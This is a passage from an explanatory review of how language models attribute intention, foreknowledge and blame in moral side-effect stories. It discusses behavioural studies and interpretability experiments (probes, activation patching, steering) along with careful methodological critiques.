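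GPT-4 had the opposite problem. When the remark implied that the speaker knew, 17 of its 90 responses were unsure, compared with none of the 298 from people. After the neutral remark, 42 of its 90 responses were unsure, compared with 28 of 303 from people. This uncertainty shouldn't matter much in the chairman story, where the vice-president states the side effect outright. But if a story only implied that the chairman had read an environmental report, GPT-4's response might leave open whether he foresaw the harm. A researcher could then mistake uncertainty about the chairman's knowledge for a judgment that foreseeing harm doesn't make it intentional.

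### Accidental and attempted harm

Psychologists separate a person's state of mind from the outcome by varying both. Suppose a cook serves mushrooms to a guest.

| What the cook believes | The guest falls ill | The guest is fine |
|---|---|---|
| The mushrooms are safe | Accidental harm | No harm, none intended |
| The mushrooms are poisonous, and she wants to poison him | Intentional harm | Attempted harm |

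A judge who considers only outcomes condemns the cook whenever the guest falls ill, while one who considers only her state of mind condemns any attempt to poison him, even if the mushrooms turn out to be harmless.

*Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* reports that both intention (η² = 0.76) and outcome (η² = 0.65) had large effects on how permissible people found an act, where η² is the share of variation associated with each factor. Participants judged accidental harm more permissible than intentional harm, though the institutionalised adolescents were less forgiving of accidents than the comparison group.

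Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states When they matter to moral judgments and when they dont*, describe experiments by Fiery Cushman in which people judged an act wrong mainly to the extent that the agent wanted and expected harm, whether or not any harm followed. But outcomes can also affect what people think was in the agent's mind, which Kupfer and colleagues call "backwards inference". Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, report the odd result that people attributed *less* knowledge to an artificial agent when it caused harm than when it got lucky and caused none. The outcome can therefore affect how people answer even an apparently factual question about what an agent knew.

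The mushroom cases separate what the cook expects from what happens, but not from what she wants, because the cook who expects to poison her guest also wants to. Testing a foreseen side effect would require another version, in which she knows the mushrooms will upset one guest's stomach but serves them because everyone else loves them.

*DecodingTrust (2023)* reports that GPT models could classify an immoral action as moral when its description called it unintentional. The test measured how well models recognise immoral acts, so these answers counted as errors. But people excuse accidents too, so some of the answers may have been reasonable. To find out, researchers would need to compare believable accidents with cases where "unintentionally" is an implausible excuse.

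A brief search in October 2026 found no study that gave language models all four versions of such stories, though one may well exist. In the closest study, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) kept the outcomes bad and varied what the people involved knew and whether they acted deliberately, acted freely, could have prevented the harm and had a duty to prevent it. They tested 32 models on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame, in English and Chinese. Some of the stories follow classic psychology experiments, and others are rewritten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

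In one story, set during an artillery exercise, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings, not knowing that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader knows about the workers but chooses that building anyway. A soldier who also knows carries out the order, and the strike injures the workers. The models rate each man's responsibility, and separately his blame, as high, medium, low or none.

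A judge who considered only the outcome would treat all three men alike, because they all contributed to the same injuries. The general's case resembles the accidental harm in the mushroom example. The platoon leader's case is close to a foreseen side effect, since he expects the injuries but the exercise would go just as well without them. The story leaves open whether he wants anyone hurt. Yu and colleagues allow for this by defining intention as performing the action deliberately, whether or not the person wants its result.

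Two psychology experts answered the same questions, and the researchers kept only those on which the experts agreed. The best model, Grok-4.3, chose the same level as the experts on 58% of questions, averaged over responsibility and blame and over four ways of prompting. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%, while a small text classifier trained for the task reached 43% on responsibility and 32% on blame. Within each classic story, Grok's ranking of the people correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.63 on average. Many of its errors could therefore be disagreements about the exact level rather than about who deserved more blame.

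The correlation shows that Grok responded to more than the badness of the outcome, but the reason may not have been what each person knew, since the general, the platoon leader and the soldier also differ in rank and in how freely they could choose. A clearer test would keep the general's role fixed and change only whether someone had told him about the workers. Researchers would also need to ask whether he intended the injuries, because a blame rating doesn't measure judgments of intention.

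### Similar verdicts, different motives

A model can match people's moral judgments while attributing different aims to the person in the story. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) uses a story in which a physician learns of fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models and two groups of people rated the physician's moral character and possible motives from 1 to 6.

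The table shows how the average ratings changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent. The human figures come from the smaller group, which had 125 people.

| Who answered | Moral character | Duty as a motive | Helping others as a motive | Harming a colleague as a motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | +2.55 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
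| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +3.62 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +2.21 | +4.95 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.62 | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.93 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

Like people, all five models judged the physician who reported the fraud more favorably and attributed a stronger sense of duty to the physician. But the models also attributed a much stronger wish to help others, while people on average didn't. People suspected more strongly that the physician wanted to harm a colleague, while most models showed little such suspicion or a slight decrease in it. DeepSeek-V3's character rating changed by almost exactly as much as people's, so comparing only that rating would have missed the difference in attributed motives.

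The models may be reasoning backwards, approving of reporting fraud and then attributing good motives to whoever does it, but the data can't establish this. Wu and Dreher collected the character and motive ratings in the same response, and the models also gave the highest rating more often than people did, which could distort the comparison. The story also doesn't separate aims from side effects. The physician surely foresees that a colleague will get into trouble, but readers have to guess whether that is a goal or an unwelcome consequence.

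The way people judge intention isn't necessarily the right standard for models. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment (2024)* points out that a model influenced by outcomes in the same way as people might better predict what people will infer. But if we give models more responsibility, we may want them to judge intentions without that influence. For instance, a model that helps a manager handle complaints might need to predict that a customer will think a delay was deliberate, without concluding that it was.

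### What later tests measure as intention

Some newer tests use the word "intention" for something different from an aim. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (Quan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduces Attributional Natural Language Inference, a framework in which a model guesses an intention that would explain someone's behaviour and then draws conclusions from it. In the paper's introductory example, "intention" does mean an aim. A chief executive cancels a meeting for signing a takeover deal while the board talks to another bidder, and a model has to decide whether the company wants to start a bidding war or needs more time to check the deal.

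Their experiment, however, uses a word game with six players. Five receive the same word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, receives a different one, such as "apple". Everyone describes their own word in a sentence, then votes on who the spy is. Quan and colleagues treat a player's role, spy or citizen, as that player's intention. But nobody tells the players their roles, so a player can have the "intention" of a spy without knowing it. This differs from everyday speech, in which people have some idea of what they intend.

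The researchers tested four models, including GPT-4o, with different amounts of help. Agents that guessed the other players' roles and checked their reasoning with a theorem prover (software that verifies logical arguments) won an average of 17% of games as the spy. Agents that didn't guess roles won about 10%, judging by the reported improvement. This is evidence that the extra steps help a model play the game, but we can infer little from it about how the model would judge the chairman.

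A citizen in the game can cause an effect that she foresees but doesn't want. Giving a clear clue shows the others that she has the common word, but she can also expect it to help the spy blend in. The players only have to identify each other's roles. They never judge whether she intended to help the spy.

ToMBench, which Zhuang Chen and colleagues released in 2024, is much broader. Van Duijn and colleagues describe it as having 2,860 items in English and Chinese, covering eight tasks and 31 social abilities. The items span a standard list of mental states, including intentions, beliefs, desires and knowledge. For the task it calls the Unintended Outcome test, the textbook cites a 2001 study of emotion recognition in autism. Despite the task's name, nothing in the textbook's account indicates that it separates what a character foresees from what the character wants. A high ToMBench score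 therefore isn't evidence that a model makes this distinction, even though some of the stories may involve a foreseen side effect.

### How the results stand in 2026

Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that "current frontier LLMs perform on a par with humans across different tests". They cite papers from 2023 and 2024, so those papers can't establish how the frontier models of 2026 perform. One of the papers, by Strachan and colleagues, also only partly supports the claim. GPT-4 matched or exceeded people on four of the five kinds of test but not on faux pas, while GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B both scored below people on irony.

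The same textbook describes several less favourable results. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly better than chance on ExploreToM, a 2024 test whose creators used a program to search for difficult stories about beliefs. Training on such stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. On ToMATO, a 2025 test built from conversations in which the speakers have different information, even strong models scored below people, particularly on false beliefs. *Doing Things with Words (2025)* found no consistent sign that GPT-4o-mini, a small model, attributed beliefs to characters when it chose their actions in simulated scenes.

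Van Duijn and colleagues also describe a gap between predicting what someone will do and acting on the prediction. For example, a model might correctly predict that an opponent will play rock, then play scissors. In a side-effect story, a model might similarly state correctly that nobody warned the chairman about the environment, then call the harm intentional because it was bad. Asking what the chairman knew and whether he harmed the environment intentionally, in separate chats so that one answer can't influence the other, would show whether the model uses what it knows about his ignorance.

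Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help models on theory-of-mind tests. Gong and colleagues (2026) compared models on three such tests, including ToMBench. Accuracy tended to fall as the models reasoned for longer, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini could become less accurate when made to reason more. A more structured method called thought-tracing, in which a model lists several hypotheses about a character's state of mind and reweighs them after each action, did better while using shorter reasoning. This method resembles the observer that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues modelled for Hank's trolley choices.

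## Evidence from inside the models

The studies described so far rely on what models answer, and two models can give the same answer for different reasons. A model might call the chairman's harm intentional because of what he knew, because the outcome was bad, or because the word "harm" makes "yes" a more likely reply. When a company publishes a model's parameters, researchers can also look at the numbers the model computes between reading a story and answering, and can change those numbers to see whether the answer changes.

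### Layers, activations, probes and patching

A language model processes text in a series of layers, of which Llama-3.1-8B has 32. It first turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state, and each layer then adds something to the list:

*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ

Here *h*ₗ is the hidden state after layer *l*, *a*ₗ is what the layer's attention heads bring in from earlier tokens, and *m*ₗ is what the layer computes from the token's own hidden state. The scores for the next token come from the last token's hidden state after the final layer. All these intermediate numbers are the model's activations, which differ for every text, unlike the parameters, which are fixed after training.

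A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label from activations. For example, they could collect hidden states from hundreds of stories, label each story by whether the person knew what would happen, and fit this formula:

*P*(knew) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

The fitted weights *w* define a direction in the space of hidden states. The further a hidden state lies along this direction, the higher the probe's estimated probability that the person knew.

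If the probe works on new stories, the hidden states contain information about what the person knew, or about something that goes along with it, such as the word "knew". But the model may not use that information. For example, a probe could probably detect whether a story mentions babies, even if babies made no difference to the rating.

To find out which activations affect a model's answer, researchers have to change them. In activation patching, they replace some of the activations in one run with values from another run or another model, then run the remaining layers. They can also add a direction to a hidden state or remove one from it. If the answer changes, the altered activations can affect it. But a hidden state carries many kinds of information, so replacing all of it doesn't show which kind mattered.

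### Where harmful and beneficial stories differ

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* is the most direct attempt to find the side-effect effect inside a model. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli examined three of the models that had rated their 80 side-effect stories: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

They first recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, after every layer. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states over the 40 harmful stories and over the 40 beneficial ones, then took the size of the difference:

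δₗ = | average *h*ₗ for harm − average *h*ₗ for help |

Raimondi and colleagues did this separately for the base and fine-tuned versions. The base models showed hardly any difference at any layer, while the fine-tuned models showed large differences in the middle and later layers. They conclude that the bias from fine-tuning is located in the layers that deal most with meaning.

The differences in the fine-tuned models are weak evidence of a bias about intention, because the two sets of stories differ in content, as with Bill's lethal gadget and Robyn's helpful invention. A model that follows the stories should have different activations for the two even if it rates both side effects as completely unintentional. One check would be to ask the models an unrelated question about the same stories, such as how many people appear in them. If the same layers still showed the same differences, those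 differences would come from the stories' content rather than from judgments about intention.

It is harder to explain why the base models show almost no differences, because a model that predicts text well has to distinguish killing from helping somewhere. It might do so at the words themselves but carry little of the distinction forward to the last token. The size of the activations could also matter. If fine-tuning or later layers made all activations larger, the difference between harm and help would grow too, so researchers should compare it with the difference between two random halves of the harmful stories.

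### Feeding base activations to a fine-tuned model

A difference in activations doesn't show that it affects the ratings, so Raimondi and colleagues turned to patching. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the base model on a story and record its hidden states after layer *l*.
2. Give these to layer *l* + 1 of the fine-tuned model, and let its remaining layers produce a rating.
3. Do this for all 80 stories and subtract the average rating for help from the average for harm.
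4. Repeat for every layer.

Patching reduced the gap to as little as 0.00 in Llama (from 1.60) and Mistral (from 1.67), and 0.03 in Gemma (from 3.83). The researchers conclude that the bias is located in particular layers and that replacing the activations at a single critical layer is enough to remove it.

"A single layer" is misleading, however. Layer 20 receives only the hidden states after layer 19, so if base activations replace them, nothing that the fine-tuned model computed in its first 19 layers can affect the rating. The published procedure therefore joins the first part of the base model to the last part of the fine-tuned one, and undoes all the fine-tuning up to that point. If researchers patch after the final layer, the result is almost entirely the base model, which has little or no gap. So a gap close to zero at *some* layer is unsurprising. The earliest layer after which the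 gap stays small would be more informative.

Choosing the best layer after seeing the results also makes patching look more effective than it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that patching left a true gap of 0.6 at each of Llama's 32 layers, and that each measured gap had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The smallest of the 32 measured gaps would, on average, be about two standard deviations below 0.6, which is very close to zero. Researchers could avoid this bias by choosing the layer on 40 of the stories and measuring the gap on the other 40. Even so, the fall in Gemma's gap from 3.83 to 0.03 is very unlikely to be due to chance, so patching almost certainly reduces that gap.

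The figures are suspiciously low. The unpatched base models had gaps of 0.24 for Llama, 0.06 for Mistral and 0.51 for Gemma, so replacing part of a fine-tuned model with part of a base model made the gap smaller than in either model. Choosing the best layer would produce this, and so would a patched model that no longer responds much to the stories. The procedure collects one rating per story at each layer. If those ratings are whole numbers, the gap can change only in steps of 1/40, or 0.025, so Gemma's 0.03 probably means the two sets of 40 ratings differed by one point in total.

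A gap of zero could also mean several things, and Raimondi and colleagues report only the gaps after patching, not the ratings behind them. A patched model would have no gap if it rated every side effect at 0, like the aim judge, or at 10, like the foresight judge. It would also have no gap if it wrote "5" after any prompt, but then its ratings would not reflect intention. To distinguish these possibilities, we would need the model's average ratings and its ratings of the same obvious cases that would test the base models, a poisoning and an accident. If the patched model still rated the poisoning as far more intentional than the accident, its zero gap would be much more impressive.

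Patching in the other direction would also help. If the bias is in the fine-tuned model's activations at some layer, giving those activations to the later layers of the base model should produce a gap between harm and help. If no gap appears, the later layers of the fine-tuned model must also contribute to the bias.

### Other effects of patching

Raimondi and colleagues gave the patched models four standard tests to check whether patching had damaged them. They patched layer 11 in Llama, layer 15 in Mistral and layer 19 in Gemma, which they chose because they were near the middle and had a low gap. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points in Llama, 0.2 in Mistral and 1.5 in Gemma, and they describe the patch as surgical.

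Some changes are much larger than the averages. The table gives the share of correct answers on MMLU, which has exam questions on many subjects, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common false beliefs.

| Model | Test | Base | Fine-tuned | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 0.634 | 0.681 | 0.644 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.541 | 0.534 |
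| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 0.595 | 0.534 | 0.593 |
| Mistral-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.426 | 0.559 | 0.461 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MMLU | 0.690 | 0.719 | 0.697 |
| Gemma-2-9B | TruthfulQA | 0.454 | 0.602 | 0.554 |

Mistral lost almost ten points on TruthfulQA, but its average barely moved because it gained six points on MMLU and three on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations. Patching this model to make its moral judgments more consistent would also have made it considerably more likely to repeat popular myths.

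On MMLU, patching reversed about four-fifths of the change that fine-tuning had made in Llama and Gemma, and nearly all of it in Mistral, where fine-tuning had lowered the score. We would expect this if the patch removes much of the effect of fine-tuning in general, including the side-effect gap. None of the four tests measures whether a model can still tell an intended outcome from an accident.

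Even if the patch removed only the gap, this wouldn't show that fine-tuning created the gap. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that base models contain "latent asymmetries" from human writing, which fine-tuning then amplifies. On that account, the base activations contain some bias but don't lead the later layers to express it.

### When moral value affects other ratings

Perhaps the models rate harmful side effects differently because moral value affects their ratings of almost everything. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested this by asking about grammar and prices, where morality should make no difference.

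The researchers wrote sentences about 17 actions, from donating a kidney to a stranger to selling fake cancer drugs, and made four versions of each sentence with more and more grammatical mistakes. People's ratings of grammar were practically unrelated to their ratings of morality, with a correlation of 0.05. The correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.33 for fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, even though the sentence is grammatical and only the action it describes is wrong.

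The effect was even stronger for ratings of economic value. The researchers added a background object, such as a cheap or an expensive watch, to sentences about the same actions. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the action, and only weakly with what the object cost. Some commercial models also showed the effect, including GPT-5.4 nano, with a correlation of 0.46. For grammar, however, Cho and colleagues found significant confusion mostly in models with published parameters.

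They then looked for the cause in the activations. They subtracted the average activations for 48 sentences about bad actions from the average for 48 about good ones, which gave them a moral direction. While the model rated the sentences, they reversed the part of its hidden state that lay along this direction, because removing that part hadn't worked reliably in their checks. At the best layer, the correlation between Qwen2.5-7B's ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55, and its grammar ratings also improved at some layers. This layer was again selected because it gave the best result, but the improvement makes it much more likely that moral information had been interfering with the ratings.

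Cho and colleagues also compared base and fine-tuned versions of three models, including Gemma-2-9B. In the activations of both versions, moral value overlapped with grammatical and economic value. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that base Gemma-2-9B hardly distinguishes harmful stories from beneficial ones. The two studies used different sentences and may have examined different points in the text. Still, it would be risky to conclude from the side-effect stories that base models lack moral distinctions for fine-tuning to build on.

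But the confusion can't explain the side-effect effect in any simple way. Bad actions *lowered* the ratings of grammar and price, whereas bad side effects raise the ratings of intention. A general tendency to give bad things low numbers would produce the opposite of the human pattern. All three ratings could instead shift in whichever direction makes the bad case look worse, since "intentionally" makes Bill look worse just as "ungrammatical" makes a sentence look worse. Researchers could test this by reversing the moral direction while a model rates the 80 stories. If the gap shrank while the model still distinguished poisonings from accidents, that would be stronger evidence about the gap than joining two models.

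### Moral content or the word "morally"

A component that responds to a moral sentence might be responding to its moral content, to good and bad in general, or to a particular word. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* separates these possibilities in seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models and the fine-tuned version of each.

Davide Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of phrases that differ in only a few tokens, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Each phrase led into "is morally" or just "is", and they measured how much more probability a model gave to continuations like "right" and "good" than to ones like "wrong" and "bad". They then ran the model on the worse phrase again, replacing one attention head's output with its output from the better phrase. The change in the score measures that head's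 effect. Patching this way is cleaner than joining a base model to a fine-tuned one, because both runs use the same model and the texts are nearly identical.

For each model, the researchers picked the ten heads that seemed most specific to moral sentences. They tested these heads on new pairs, some about moral mistakes and others about rudeness, imprudence, ugly work or bad reasoning. Five people who didn't know the intended categories had checked the pairs. If the heads were specific to morality, they should have accounted for a larger share of the total effect on moral pairs than on the others. Their share was the same for both kinds when the prompt included the word "morally" (a ratio of 1.00, interval 0.92 to 1.07), and slightly smaller for moral pairs when it didn't (0.90, interval 0.84 to 0.96).

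The same heads therefore help a model judge both mocking a child and citing a statistic without checking it. Without the word "morally", they also had the same share in cases where something good or bad happened to a person and nobody's conduct was in question, so calling them moral components would be a mistake. They do affect the answers, since removing their output took away a fifth to a quarter of a model's preference for the better phrase.

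Single words have an even more striking effect. Liga and colleagues identified recurring activation patterns, known as features, that appeared to separate moral prompts from neutral ones. They then swapped the last word of the prompts for 91 of these features in one layer of Llama-3.2-1B.

| Prompt | Usual ending | Average activation | Swapped ending | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | "morally" | 0.150 | "typically" | 0.007 |
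| Neutral | "typically" or similar | 0.001 | "morally" | 0.096 |

The features mostly followed the word. A researcher who had compared only the two usual endings would have reported 91 features for moral content.

The side-effect stories need similar controls. The chairman story is a good starting point because its harm and help versions are almost identical. Researchers could then use the New Jersey version, in which the program lowers or raises sales, to test whether a component responds to moral harm or to any bad result. People show the asymmetry in that version too, so the effect could come from a component that responds to how good or bad a result is in general.

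Liga and colleagues did find some information specific to morality. In seven of eight models, removing or exchanging a direction associated with moral words weakened the preference for the better phrase in moral pairs by 2% to 11%, and had less effect on the other pairs. They also found that largely the same heads produced the effect before and after fine-tuning. Across heads, each head's share of the effect in a base model correlated with its share in the fine-tuned version at 0.87 to 0.97. At least for short phrases, then, fine-tuned models seem to judge good and bad with much the same heads as their base versions. If the side-effect gap depends on these heads, fine-tuning may have changed how strongly they affect an intention rating without creating a new mechanism.

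### Probes for intention and foreknowledge

None of these experiments looks for what the person in a story aimed at or foresaw. Yu and colleagues come closest, in the October 2026 study that included the artillery story from the previous section. They scored models' verdicts on responsibility and blame, and also examined the activations of five fairly small models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B.

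The researchers trained a probe for each of the five factors in their stories: intention (by which they mean deliberate action), freedom, foreknowledge (including what the person should have foreseen), the ability to prevent the harm, and a duty to prevent it. The models reasoned step by step, and the probes read the hidden state just before the model gave its verdict of "high", "medium", "low" or "no". For the constructed stories, the researchers trained each probe on seven types of situation and tested it on an eighth, so it couldn't succeed just by recognising a familiar plot.

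The probes for intention and duty approached 90% accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen models, compared with 50% for random guessing. The probes were less accurate for foreknowledge, especially in the two smallest models. When the researchers shuffled the labels before training, accuracy fell to about chance, as expected. They also trained classifiers on short letter sequences from the stories, without using the models' activations. The probes beat these classifiers at most layers in the three larger models, but not consistently in the two smallest, where the wording alone may explain much of the probes' success.

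Duty may also have been easy for a probe to detect because, in the constructed stories, a person's role determines whether he has a duty to prevent the harm. A probe could therefore do well just by recognising who supervises whom.

Yu and colleagues then used the probes to change the models' verdicts. They took each probe's direction, removed what it shared with the other factors' directions, and added the result to the hidden state or subtracted it. Strengthening any of the five factors should increase responsibility and blame, and weakening it should reduce them. If the original verdict was "low" or "medium", a trial succeeded only if the verdict moved the right way both when the factor was strengthened and when it was weakened. To pass, a direction had to succeed on significantly more than half of the questions, compared with the unchanged model, with a random direction, and with a direction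 from a probe trained on shuffled labels.

Intention and duty passed for both responsibility and blame in all five models, at 60% and 80% of the way through the layers. Foreknowledge passed for both in the two Llama models but only for responsibility in the Qwen models. The ability to prevent the harm passed least often. Across all factors and models, 33 of 50 tests passed at 60% depth, compared with 6 at 20% depth and 9 at the final layer. The significance tests treat questions about the same story as independent, so the *p*-values are somewhat too low.

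These controls are better than the patching experiment's, but the results don't mean that the models normally reach their verdicts as people do. A direction can shift a model's verdicts as a theory of human judgment predicts even when the model's ordinary verdicts are almost unrelated to people's. Llama-3.2-1B passed the tests for intention and duty, although it matched the experts on only about 14% of responsibility questions and 16% of blame questions, where guessing would give 25%. Its ranking of who deserved more blame was essentially unrelated to theirs.

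The researchers made these changes immediately before the verdict, after the model had written its reasoning. When they instead changed the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, some directions still affected the verdict, mainly in the Llama models, but the results were much less consistent.

### Whether the probes separate intention from foreknowledge

Yu and colleagues separate intention from foreknowledge only in a limited sense, because their "intention" concerns just the *action*. The platoon leader who orders the strike has this intention even if he hopes the workers will get out in time. The chairman has it in both versions of his story, since he starts the program deliberately. The probe therefore can't show whether a model represents the harm as something he aimed at.

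Within that definition, the stories vary deliberate action and knowledge separately. In 320 of the constructed stories, each person's role fixes his duty, freedom and control, and only these two factors change. A person can act deliberately without knowing what will follow, as the general does when he approves the strike. The probes could therefore learn to distinguish deliberate action from knowledge.

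It is not clear that the researchers separated intention from foreknowledge. Subtracting the shared part of two directions removes only the simplest kind of overlap, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't make the underlying factors independent. Intention passed more tests than foreknowledge, but this is weak evidence that the two are separate, because the intention direction may just have had a stronger effect.

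All the outcomes are also bad, so a direction that mostly represented how badly someone had behaved could help a probe recognise deliberate action. Strengthening that direction would increase blame, as the theory predicts. To check for this, researchers could strengthen the intention direction and ask whether the general knew about the workers. The answer should stay the same. They could also use stories in which a deliberate act leads to something good, where greater intention should increase praise.

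Testing for aims would require new stories in which two platoon leaders both know about the workers and give the same order, but only one wants the workers hurt. If a probe could distinguish the two leaders in new situations, researchers could strengthen the probe's direction while a model read about the leader who doesn't want the workers hurt. The model should then become more likely to answer that he intended the injuries, but no more likely to answer that he knew they would happen.
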